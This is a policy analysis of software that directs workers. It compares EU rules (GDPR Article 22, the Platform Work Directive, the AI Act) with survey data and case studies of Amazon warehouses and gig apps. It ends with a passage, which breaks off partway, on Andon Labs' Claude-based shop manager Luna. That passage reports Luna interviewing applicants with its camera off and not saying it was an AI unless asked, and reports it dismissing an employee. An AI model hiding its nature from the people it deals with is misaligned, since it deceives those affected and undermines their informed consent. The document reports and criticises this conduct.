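Protection mostly increases towards the bottom of the table. UNI, the 2020 agreement and the European Parliament all mention dismissal explicitly, and the Welsh partners give it their strictest treatment. None of them reserves minute-by-minute instructions for a person. The EESC opinion of 2018 is the exception. It is strict about a job made up of instructions but calls for little at dismissal beyond the possibility of human intervention. Cant gives the same rights at every step, but they are worth less at the first, the individual instruction, because a picker's order will reach the customer before an appeal body has considered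 whether the instruction was right.

It would be impractical for a person to approve every instruction the AI gives. A warehouse picker who collects 100 items an hour receives 800 instructions in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor with 20 pickers would have to approve 16,000, which allows 1.8 seconds for each. Nobody could judge an instruction in that time, so the warehouse would be paying the supervisor to approve instructions without assessing them.

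There is still a case for having a person set the target of 100, because that one decision governs all 16,000 instructions and a person has time to make it properly. Yet none of the four texts requires this. UNI would have the employer consult workers about the system, and Cant would have the employer bargain with them, which may be better than reserving the decision for a manager who never has to meet the target.

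The gap also matters at dismissal. Suppose a manager spends a full hour on the picker's case, which is surely consistent with the Welsh guidance. The file shows a target of 100, a rate of 80 and three warnings. If the software's record leaves out the blocked aisle, a conscientious manager may reach the same conclusion as a careless one. When a guideline reserves the last decision for a person, that person judges a case that software has already put together.

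### The Oxford proposals

*Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), by a group of Oxford lawyers led by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, tries to define more precisely the role people should have. It proposes rules for legislators to adopt, starting with outright prohibitions. These would bar employers from monitoring workers outside work or in private conversations, and from using software to manipulate workers emotionally or psychologically, to predict whether they will exercise their legal rights, or to persuade them not to. A company could not, for example, calculate which pickers were likely to join a union. The Welsh list of uses to rule out, published a year later, has several similar entries.

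Adams-Prassl and colleagues would also ban fully automated dismissal. They call this putting a human "in the loop", and propose three other roles for humans. Humans "before the loop" are the workers and representatives an employer would have to inform and consult before introducing a system. Humans "after the loop" review decisions when workers ask. Humans "above the loop" assess the system's impact.

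For the picker, this would mean that a person decides on dismissal, the cut in shifts is reviewed, and the pickers' representatives can object to the target beforehand. The scanner could still direct the picker to every shelf. The prohibitions limit what an employer may find out and how it may use that knowledge, but none of them forbids software to give orders. So the strictest proposals barely address the objection to machine direction itself. They fit the republican view better, because they take certain powers away from the employer, whether a person or a machine would have used them.

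Compliance with prohibitions on monitoring is easier to check than compliance with rules about human involvement. An inspector can establish whether a company records conversations in the canteen, but would find it much harder to establish whether a manager really made the decision to dismiss someone. A company could therefore evade the ban on automated dismissal by hiring someone to agree with the software.

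### Ethics and power

Some critics think AI ethics guidelines in general avoid the main issue. Cant describes much of the debate on AI ethics as "superficial, self-congratulatory and out of touch", because managers, owners and shareholders have had more influence over it than the people their systems affect. Matthew Cole, Cant and two colleagues had made the case at greater length in *Politics by Automatic Means?* (2022), arguing that most guidelines are limited to privacy, transparency and non-discrimination and contain little about working conditions.

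A study of 84 sets of AI principles, cited by Cant, gives this some support. Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of the sets, while freedom and autonomy ranked seventh by frequency, dignity ninth and solidarity last. These lower-ranked values matter most to someone who objects to taking orders from a machine, or to having no say over whoever programmed it.

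A company can satisfy the popular values without giving up any power. It can publish the formula behind the target of 100 items, check that older pickers do not fare worse under it, store the data securely and name a manager who is responsible. The next month it can raise the target to 110. If it repeated the same steps, the pickers would have little basis for objecting under the expert group's 2019 guidelines.

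The charge is less fair to the guidelines written about work. UNI is a union federation, the Welsh partners include unions, and the ILO commission asked for workers and managers to negotiate the design of work. But employers can usually ignore these guidelines. UNI handles this problem best because it wrote its principles as demands for negotiators instead of relying on employers' goodwill. An agreement that includes these demands is enforceable in many countries, but this helps only workers whose union is strong enough to get one.

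Cant defends principles on other grounds. The arguments made in debates about principles tend to shape later legislation, so workers who stay out of those debates will find the legislation already settled. Principles are also easier to adapt than statutes when the technology changes. Publicity can also give principles some force. Fairwork, the research project behind the GPAI principles, scores platform companies against its own standards of fair work and publishes the results. By 2022 it credited this scoring with more than a hundred improvements for workers at 33 platforms. That is Fairwork's own count, and some of the companies might have made the changes anyway, but a public score puts pressure on them in a way that a statement of values does not.

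The history of the EESC's position partly supports this defence and partly undermines it. The idea of human control passed from an advisory opinion into guidelines, agreements and eventually proposals for legislation. But after a nearly unanimous vote, the expert group left out the demand that no worker should be a machine's executor, and the committee did not insist on it. For workplaces without a union, Cant suggests that companies review their AI principles through anonymous consultation. Pickers could then say that 100 items an hour is too fast, but the company would not have to lower the rate.

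## What the law requires of employers who manage by software

Three EU laws turn parts of the human-in-command principle into duties that workers or regulators can enforce. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Platform Work Directive reserves a few decisions for people. The AI Act sets conditions for the AI systems that employers use to manage staff. All three allow software to give workers orders. As of December 2026, only the GDPR applies in full across the EU.

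### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice also treated it as a prohibition in the SCHUFA case.

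A company can still let software decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22 provides for this human review only after the software has decided.

Article 22 would cover the warehouse picker's dismissal if software carried it out by itself, and probably a software decision to cut half her shifts. It is unlikely to cover the loss of one shift, and an instruction to go to a shelf is far too minor. It does not cover the target of 100 items an hour, because the target applies to every picker and Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals. It also does not cover a dismissal that a manager approves, unless the approval was a formality. Courts have had to decide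 how much human involvement is enough.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the rule so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present an employer has to explain why the contract needs software to decide, which is difficult for dismissals because managers have always been able to dismiss people without it. The change may not be adopted. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appears to keep the structure of Article 22 unchanged.

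### Decisions that only a person can make

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is stricter. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". The article makes no exception for contracts, consent or emergencies. If a company suspects at two in the morning that a stranger is using a courier's account, it needs a member of staff on duty to suspend it.

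The directive allows software to make most other management decisions. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, list "giving instructions" among the managerial functions that algorithms increasingly take over. So the European Parliament and Council knew that software was directing people, and chose to regulate the practice rather than forbid it.

Companies must evaluate these systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives. The staff who oversee the software need the authority to override it, and the company must not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection partly answers Cant's objection that supervisors may have reasons to let a bad decision through. It covers an overseer who restores a courier's account, but it does not address bonuses that depend on keeping delivery times down.

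The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, whether or not they use AI, so a company cannot avoid it by calling the software's output a recommendation. It also contains several of the prohibitions that Adams-Prassl and colleagues proposed, and bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules on data and automated decisions up to the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

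But a directive takes effect through national laws, and most governments missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed theirs, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. StartupCafe's *România schimbă regulile de business pentru platforme* reports that Romania's labour ministry had put a draft emergency ordinance out for consultation, with fines of up to 400,000 lei for some repeated breaches.

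Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting, hoping the EU will weaken the directive as employers' groups have asked. The Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late to implement a directive on whistleblowers.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, which leaves them legal but places duties on their suppliers and the employers that use them. It does not reserve any management decision for a person. The high-risk list in point 4 of the Act's Annex III, which Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* quotes, covers AI used in recruitment and in decisions on promotion, termination or the terms of work. It also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour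 or personal traits.

Examples from the European Commission show how it would apply this. In one, a food-delivery app tells couriers that it expects high demand in a certain area between 1 and 2 pm. The system falls outside point 4 because couriers can ignore the message, the company keeps no record of who did, and nobody loses work. In another, a scheduling program is high-risk because it ranks staff partly by punctuality and customer ratings, gives the best shifts to those at the top, and moves people down if they decline priority shifts. The Commission's distinction resembles the one between advice and direction, since it depends largely on what happens to a worker who doesn't comply.

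In a third example, an online tutoring platform automatically suspends teachers for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row, and later closes the account if ratings remain low. The Commission counts this as termination, so the system is high-risk. The AI Act alone would allow the platform to keep suspending teachers automatically as long as it met its duties under the Act, but the Platform Work Directive would require a person to make each of those decisions.

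Interpretations differ on how many tools the Act covers. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, tells employers that tools for hiring, firing and managing performance are generally not high-risk, though it adds that the position is not always clear-cut. The Commission's draft guidelines suggest a broader reading. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that under them a system can be high-risk even if a manager formally makes the decision, provided its output heavily influences how workers are evaluated. On that reading, an employer could not avoid the high-risk category just by having someone sign off on the system's results. Simple software that follows a rule written entirely by people may still fall outside the Act.

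Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its logs for at least six months. Before using the system, employers must also tell workers and their representatives about it. Where AI identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Neither article requires anyone to approve other outputs, including dismissals, before they take effect.

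The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). For the systems in Annex III, which include those used at work, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. Many guides still give the old date. Until the new date, an employer can use a high-risk system to manage staff without meeting the requirements of Articles 14 and 26. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

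### One delivery rider

Suppose a rider in Milan delivers meals for an app that gives the best-paid orders to riders with the highest ratings. A slow restaurant makes several of her deliveries late, and customers lower her rating from 4.8 to 4.4. Her weekly income drops from €400 to €300. Two weeks later her rating falls below 4.2, the point at which the company suspends riders.

The table compares what she can demand with what a rider in Berlin can demand in the same situation. It assumes that Italy's law gives the first rider the rights set out in the directive, and that the Berlin rider relies on the GDPR because Germany has no equivalent law.

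| Stage | Rider in Milan | Rider in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| The app allocates orders | Software can decide. By her first working day, she must know the main factors it considers and how much each one counts. She can ask for an explanation of a decision. | Software can decide. She can ask for the data the company holds about her, but Article 22 is unlikely to cover a single order. |
| Her rating falls and she gets fewer orders | Software can decide, unless the cut amounts to restricting her account. She can discuss it with a contact person, request a review, and take her ratings to another app. | Software can decide if the effect is minor or an exception applies. She can have inaccurate data corrected. |
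| The company suspends her account | A person must decide. She must get written reasons by the day the suspension starts, and can request a review. | Software can decide only if an exception applies. If the exception is the contract or her consent, she can demand human intervention and contest the decision. |

The second stage is the hardest to classify. If the app offered the rider in Milan almost no orders, her account would be open but useless, and a court might well find this as harmful as suspension. If she lost a quarter of her income instead, a company would say that this was a normal result of allocating orders. The directive sets no threshold, so a company could try to avoid Article 10(5) by offering riders so little work that they leave.

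At the third stage, she can insist that a person make the decision, but she can't make the company change its rule. The company must correct a decision if it infringes her rights, but not just because it is harsh. If the rules say that riders below 4.2 lose their accounts, a member of staff can apply them, give "rating of 4.1" as the reason, and confirm the suspension on review. She would need that person to look into the slow restaurant, and the directive does not specify how thorough the decision has to be.

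The company's answer can also be due after its deadline for correcting the decision. It has two weeks from her request to answer, but must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. If she waits ten days before making the request, the correction is due on day 14 and the answer on day 24. By day 24 she would have lost about €1,000, even at her reduced income. If the company can no longer correct the decision, it has to compensate her.

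Her rights also depend on whether she is an employee. If she is self-employed, a person must still decide on the suspension, but the directive's ban on systems that put undue pressure on workers does not cover her. She may also lose the rights to an explanation and a review, because that article excludes "business users", a category from an older EU law on online platforms. The company therefore has a reason to argue that its riders are self-employed. But the directive presumes that a rider is an employee if the facts indicate direction and control, unless the company proves otherwise. Those facts include the use of automated systems to organise the work, so a company that directs its riders closely through an app makes the presumption easier to invoke.

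The rider in Berlin cannot sue the company under the directive, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. German courts must interpret existing German law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she might be able to claim damages from the German state for losses the delay caused her.

Both riders will eventually also be able to use Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets people ask for a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harmed them (*Deployer obligations*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR). Article 86 has not been postponed, but the rules on which systems are high-risk have, so the riders probably can't use it before December 2027.

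### Warehouses, shops and offices

The Platform Work Directive does not cover warehouse pickers whom a company employs directly. In its resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, adopted on 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law for every worker and employer in the EU. The resolution uses the directive's definition of systems that manage workers, so the proposed law would cover simple software as well as AI.

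Its list of decisions that a human should always take is longer than the directive's and includes hiring, disciplinary action, contracts and pay. Workers would have a right to an explanation of decisions about task allocation, performance evaluation and scheduling, and to a review if they thought a decision had infringed their rights.

The cut in the picker's shifts could count as either disciplinary action or scheduling. If the company takes away shifts to punish slow picking, a person must make the decision, but software that simply gives more hours to faster pickers can act alone. The picker loses the same shifts either way, and the company would have a strong reason to call it scheduling.

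The resolution would have more influence on the target of 100 items an hour. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating a system that directly affects pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time, and the consultation would cover workload and work intensity. Labour inspectors would check the effects on health. The Parliament's demand for human oversight of all decisions can only mean watching how a system behaves overall, since nobody could check a warehouse's instructions one by one. The members said such systems should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained".

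The Commission said, in the reply that Agence Europe quotes, that legislation would depend on its consultation of employers and unions, which ended on 28 September 2026. Its ideas on algorithmic management centred on transparency in automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* (2026). Neither measure would by itself require a person to make any of the decisions.

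The Commission had not published the resulting proposal, the Quality Jobs Act, by the start of December. Aloisi and De Stefano reported in Social Europe that its executive vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to have it adopted early that month, with a chapter on algorithmic management. In August it was still unclear whether the Commission would propose one law or several, or new measures in all five of its priority areas (Angene, 2026, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*). After publication, the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on a text, and governments would then need time to apply it. For the Platform Work Directive, there were five years between the Commission's proposal in December 2021 and the deadline that most countries have now missed.

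### California and the ILO

California nearly adopted a rule like Article 10(5) for workers in general. Senate Bill 7, which its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. If an employer relied mainly on software, a person would have had to review its output along with other evidence. Employers would also have had to give workers written notice of the systems they used.

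Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, he accepted that such systems can harm workers, but called the restrictions too broad and complained that the notice requirements would apply even to businesses using harmless tools. He also said that new rules from the state's privacy agency already dealt with part of the problem. He objected mostly to the bill's reach, which left room for a narrower rule on dismissal. McNerney introduced another bill on the subject, SB 947, in 2026.

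Even if the bill had become law, it would have protected Californians less than the same wording would protect European employees. Employers in California can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, so requiring a person to make the decision does not require that person to have a good reason for it. In most EU countries, a manager who dismisses an employee must also be able to justify the dismissal under employment law.

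In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention No. 193, on decent work in the platform economy. The convention is a treaty, so it binds only the countries that ratify it. The ILO's proposals before the negotiations would have given platform workers a written explanation and human review of automated decisions that affect their work. Those proposals are closer to Article 22 than to the directive, because software could still make the decision first. Human Rights Watch is urging EU governments to ratify the convention, including the 24 that had yet to pass their own laws on platform work.

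## How much work is already directed by software

None of these laws prohibits software from giving workers orders, and some workers already get almost all their orders that way. A warehouse picker can follow a scanner's instructions for a whole shift without hearing from a supervisor, and a courier can do the same with a delivery app. Some people conclude from such jobs that machines already direct people.

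Others reply that scanners and apps are ordinary software. Employers bought them, chose the targets and can change both, so people are still in charge. The argument suits companies that want no new rules, but trade unionists also use it to stop companies denying responsibility for what their systems do. Tea Jarc of the union confederation ETUC told Euronews (2025) that companies cannot hide management decisions behind algorithms.

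The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what it means to direct someone. A human foreman directs his team even though head office sets his targets and can change them. By the same standard, software directs a warehouse picker if it chooses which shelf she goes to and she faces consequences for ignoring it. This holds whoever set the rate she works to, and whether the program uses machine learning or a fixed rule. But head office is also in command of the foreman, and a company can be in command of its software in the same way, even while the software directs workers.

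### Three surveys and their definitions

Estimates of how common this is range from 5 per cent to 90 per cent, depending on the country, who answered and what counted.

The highest figures come from an OECD survey of managers, published in February 2025. The survey counted a firm as a user of algorithmic management if it had at least one of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, according to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures from a survey of workers by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Interviewers for that survey rang random mobile numbers in late 2024 and early 2025. The newest figures come from a Eurobarometer, an EU opinion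 survey, which the Commission published in October 2026. It covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the US | The firm has at least one of 15 kinds of tool | 90% of firms in the US, 79% on average in the four European countries, 40% in Japan |
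| Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | 70,316 people of working age in all 27 EU countries | A device automatically does a particular thing to the worker | Sets hours: 24%; allocates tasks: 21%; gives instructions: 10%; sets pace: 5% |
| Eurobarometer, in The Brussels Times | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms in the EU | The firm uses AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

Part of the gap comes from counting firms in one survey and workers in another. Suppose ten firms employ 100 people each, and eight of them each use a program to draw up the rota for 25 staff. Then 80 per cent of the firms use algorithmic management, but only 20 per cent of the workers experience it.

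The OECD's definition is also very broad, because it includes collecting data about workers without processing the data. A firm that only records working hours digitally therefore counts as a user. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues treat this as monitoring and count it separately. In their survey, employers digitally monitored the hours of 37 per cent of workers, a far larger share than had their hours set by a device. They argue that a single figure for both would mix practices that hardly affect workers with others that affect them a great deal.

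The OECD's figures for specific uses are more informative. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms had a tool for instructing workers and 35 per cent had one for evaluating them. Across all six countries, 23 per cent used software to reward good performance and 14 per cent to penalise poor performance. American firms use an unusually large number of tools at once, and more than three-quarters of American managers said their firm had ten or more of the 15. According to TUAC, 55 per cent of American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6 per cent in the European countries and 8 per cent in Japan.

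Workers' answers are the best evidence of who directs whom, although the wording of the questions leaves some doubt. Interviewers asked, for example, "Are your work tasks automatically allocated to you via a device", and gave computers, tablets, smartphones and apps as examples. They also asked whether people had "to follow automated instructions or directions from a device" to complete their work. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues wanted to measure systems that need little or no human input, but the questions didn't include this condition, so a nurse whose manager writes the rota and sends it through an app might reasonably have answered yes.

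Other workers may have answered no because they didn't know that software was involved. The main results also leave out self-employed people, including many couriers and drivers, who are among the most closely directed workers. No question covered what happened to workers who ignored an instruction, which is what separates direction from advice. The closest question was whether a low rating could lead to the automatic cancellation of shifts. Seven per cent said it could, and 16 per cent did in Spain.

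The share of workers whose tasks were allocated by a device differed widely between countries, at 40 per cent in Poland but 7 per cent in Greece. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that labour-market flexibility, culture and the spread of digital tools may all contribute, but they have not yet tested these explanations. They also estimate that software directs and evaluates about 2 per cent of EU workers, or three to four million people, while digital tools monitor both their location and their computer use.

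The 42 per cent in the Eurobarometer covers firms that use algorithmic management or AI in general, not only those that manage people by software. RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reports that the definition covered systems with or without AI, including those that only make recommendations. The most common use was customer service, at 47 per cent. Monitoring performance came to 36 per cent, and logistics, planning and staff scheduling to 30 per cent. Some reports give these as shares of all the firms surveyed, but they must be shares of the users, because 47 per cent of firms can't use the tools for customer service if only 42 per cent use them at all. That means about 15 per cent of the surveyed firms monitored performance this way, and about 13 per cent used the tools for logistics, planning or scheduling.

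Most of the users described their use as limited and experimental. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 90 per cent of the companies said people took the decisions and 2 per cent used fully automated systems, although The Brussels Times gives the 2 per cent as a share of decisions. Employers were describing their own systems, and the survey left out the largest companies, which run many of the most automated warehouses.

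### Inside Amazon's warehouses

Cheon and Erickson studied how instructions reach workers at Amazon warehouses and what happens when a worker falls behind, which surveys can't show. They did so without entering a warehouse. From September 2020, EunJeong Cheon read posts in three online communities of Amazon workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. She spent two or three hours a week on this for a year, and at least 20 hours a week during two later periods. She also interviewed 16 workers by video, for 81 minutes on average. They worked at 16 warehouses in 12 American states, and none was a manager.

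People who discuss their jobs online may be unhappier at work than their colleagues, and many of the people Cheon approached refused to talk, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. So the interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how most workers feel about it.

A picker starts by scanning the barcode on her badge, which identifies her and her job to the system. The scanner then gives her a route through the shelves. At each stop she scans the container she is filling, the location and the item. The system records the time between scans and uses it to calculate her "rate", the number of items she handles per hour. In the online discussions, workers put the standard for new pickers at more than 200 an hour, which allows less than 18 seconds per item, and at 420 in peak season, which allows less than nine. One worker said that reaching 99.6 per cent of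 the rate still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse.

If a worker scans nothing for about three to five minutes, the system records "time off task", and a manager may ask her to explain the gap. One interviewee said that more than two hours of it meant immediate dismissal. Workers complained that the record was often wrong because scanners logged them out without warning and the system counted the time against them when a conveyor belt stopped.

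At this point managers have real power, because they can accept a worker's explanation and correct the record, or refuse to believe it and issue a warning. The system wrongly recorded one worker as being on an hour's break, but the worker avoided trouble because of a good relationship with management. Another said that managers recoded people's hours to make their own figures look better. Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers were the only source of unpredictability for these workers. This is evidence against Donoghue's claim that people are easier to predict than software, at least in a warehouse where everyone knows the rate.

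Software also directs some jobs in the building much more closely than others. It can follow pickers and packers because they scan everything they handle, but it can't follow the "tote runners" who bring them empty containers, so someone has to enter the runners' time by hand. Even pickers find ways round their instructions. When the scanner gives them a badly spread-out route, some log out for five minutes so that the system passes it to someone else, and log back in to get a new one. Others print the barcodes for shelves and items and scan them all in one place, which makes them look very fast.

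Cheon and Erickson cite Craig Gent, who found less human involvement in food distribution work, where managers withdrew from the shop floor and in effect left decisions to the software. Both accounts can be true if practice differs between companies. They also suggest that a picker who keeps up may well get through a shift without instructions from a person, since at Amazon managers step in mainly when her numbers look wrong.

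### Apps in India and Texas

App-based workers have fewer people to appeal to. Kumar and Narayanan interviewed Indian gig workers in the Delhi region and Bengaluru, along with 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. One of the two researchers had worked for an Indian gig platform. The sample is small, and some of the harshest examples come from the advocates and executives rather than the workers concerned.

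The apps assign orders using live and past data on demand and workers' locations. Companies also score workers on how regularly they log in, how many orders they accept, how efficiently they travel, and what customers say about them. The rules can be rigid. One app recorded a late start if a driver was five minutes behind, whatever the traffic. Another required a selfie to prove that the worker was in uniform, then penalised a man who was wearing the company T-shirt in the photograph. A food-delivery worker lost 3,200 rupees over a single customer complaint.

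Interviewees also said that orders sometimes slow down just as a worker is about to qualify for a bonus. Workers believe companies slow them deliberately. The slowdown could also happen because demand falls towards the end of a busy period, and only the company has the data to tell which explanation is right.

Workers could once take a problem to a local company representative, but platforms cut many of these jobs after the Covid-19 pandemic and now rely heavily on chatbots. Workers found chat support useful for tasks like cancelling an order mid-delivery, but much less useful for disputes about pay, penalties or deactivation. Some systems can end a worker's access after a set number of infractions, with no clear way to appeal.

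The workers' belief that people control the rules behind the app has some support. While Kumar and Narayanan were in Delhi, delivery workers went on strike because the company had cut their pay and was paying new recruits more for the same work. The strikers switched off their accounts and stopped taking orders until the company raised its rates, so someone there could evidently overrule the app, at least under pressure from a strike.

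Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas for its report *The Gig Trap* (2025). Forty of them (31 per cent) had been deactivated, and companies later cleared nearly half of those forty of wrongdoing. The survey is too small to establish a rate for the whole state. The proportion deactivated was more than twice as high in the Californian survey of Uber and Lyft drivers that Donoghue cites, which shows how much the result depends on whom researchers reach. Workers who are eventually cleared may still lose income while they wait, and those who are never cleared may include people who gave up or could not reach anyone.

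### Call centres, shops and hospitals

Software directs people in ordinary jobs too. In the survey by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, call-centre workers were more likely than average to have a device allocate their tasks and set their pace, and software rank them against colleagues. Only 69 respondents worked in call centres, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern agrees with earlier research. Cheon and Erickson cite studies of call centres where software guides agents on their tone of voice during calls.

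In shops, scheduling programs assign work to staff based on forecasts of customer demand and the skills each job needs. In healthcare, it is fairly common for software to direct work, even though digital tracking of workers' movements is not common. This may be because hospitals mostly use software to fill rotas and pass on tasks.

Software generally directs desk workers less than people who carry a device around. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues counted how many of eight practices, such as automatic task allocation and automatic ranking, each person reported. People who used only mobile devices at work reported an average of 1.62 practices, compared with 0.90 for those who used only computers. Nearly all of this software is conventional. The surveys do not separately count language models that manage staff, as one did in a shop in 2026.

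### Who is in command of what

Whether people are in command depends on the decision. In these workplaces, as in the made-up warehouse, software chooses individual instructions, people set targets and pay scales, and the employer is responsible for both, at least in name. But workers can sometimes overrule an instruction by declining an order or tricking the scanner, and the strikers in Delhi forced a company to raise its rates.

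Human involvement varies most in penalties. An Amazon manager can accept or reject a worker's explanation for a gap in her record. On some apps, software closes a worker's account, and the worker can ask only a chatbot for the reason.

One in ten EU workers has to follow automated instructions, and a device sets the working hours of almost a quarter. If the human-in-command principle means that software must never direct people, employers have already breached it on a large scale, and to comply they would have to dismantle systems that many warehouses and hospitals now depend on.

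Under a milder reading, a person must make final decisions, such as dismissal. Apps that close accounts automatically breach this requirement, and so do employers whose software cancels shifts when a rating falls, if losing shifts is serious enough to count as such a decision. Amazon's warehouses may comply, since managers judge the explanations, but only if those managers are free to disagree with the system.

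The mildest reading requires only that people choose and supervise the system and that workers can appeal. Most employers in these surveys would say they comply, and many probably do, but platforms where workers can't get past a chatbot to a person don't. Few employers would comply if the people in command had to include the workers. Some of Cheon's interviewees learned only by accident that Amazon was tracking their work, and one of the Indian workers said the company made its decisions without consulting them.

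Managers may also have the power to change a system but not use it. Someone told Kumar and Narayanan that one company's system kept enforcing performance targets while the warehouse was flooded. The managers had presumably chosen those targets and could have suspended them. They had the kind of control that most guidelines require, but it didn't help the people working in the flooded warehouse.

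## Language models as managers: the Andon Market shop

Most software that directs pickers and couriers applies rules set by someone at the company. In 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, let a language model set the rules as well as apply them. The startup put an AI agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge of a real shop with human staff. In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired one of the staff.

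Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian account of TIME magazine's report, describes the firing as the first known case of a large language model acting as a manager and deciding to dismiss a subordinate. Apps had already been closing workers' accounts automatically for years. Nearly everything known about the firing comes from Andon Labs, which published extracts from Luna's logs and gave interviews. The fired worker, whom TIME agreed not to name, did not reply to the magazine's request for comment.

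### What Luna could do

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs in 2023. They took a three-year lease for Andon Market in the wealthy Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). They gave Luna, the AI manager, $100,000 and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna had a company credit card, internet access, a phone, email and the feed from the security cameras. It chose the stock (mainly books, candles, art and games), the prices and the opening hours. The shop opened on 1 April. Customers and staff can reach Luna on a corded phone by the till.

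In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about the autonomy of its work, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day and that most needed no human input. That week it had ordered tinned seafood and changed the staff rota without asking anyone, but had reported a broken checkout tool to "the Board", its name for the people it answers to. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs to any breach, and staff there can step in through Slack. The shop's everyday decisions therefore had human oversight, but no human in the loop to approve them first.

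### Interviews with the camera off

Within five minutes of starting, Luna had set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and written a job description. More than 100 people applied. Luna interviewed about 20 of them by video call, for 5 to 15 minutes each, and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

Luna kept its camera off and did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When one remarked that she couldn't see a face, Luna answered that it was an AI and had none. Many of the others finished the call still believing they had spoken to a person, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026). When Andon Labs asked about this, Luna replied that AI management was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and probably put good ones off, Claw Times reports. That is a poor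 reason for keeping quiet, because candidates who would rather not work for an AI need to know before they accept the job. The omission also weakens the argument that an employer's right to direct workers through software comes from the contract they agreed to, at least for anyone who signed without knowing.

Andon Labs was the staff's legal employer and guaranteed their pay. When it launched the shop, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now" (Fortune, 2026). *The World's First AI Boss* (Esther, 2026) reports that Luna also hired contractors through TaskRabbit and Yelp. An AI agent with a credit card can use these ordinary hiring services much as a person does. A contractor who comes for an afternoon would not normally have the protections that Andon Labs gave its employees.

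### Seventeen late shifts

The fullest accounts of the dismissal are in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, which quotes Luna's messages, and on the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder. The following order of events comes from those two accounts and Profile's.

1. Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness after that could lead to fewer hours or dismissal.
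2. The handbook dropped out of the model's limited working memory, and Luna stopped applying it.
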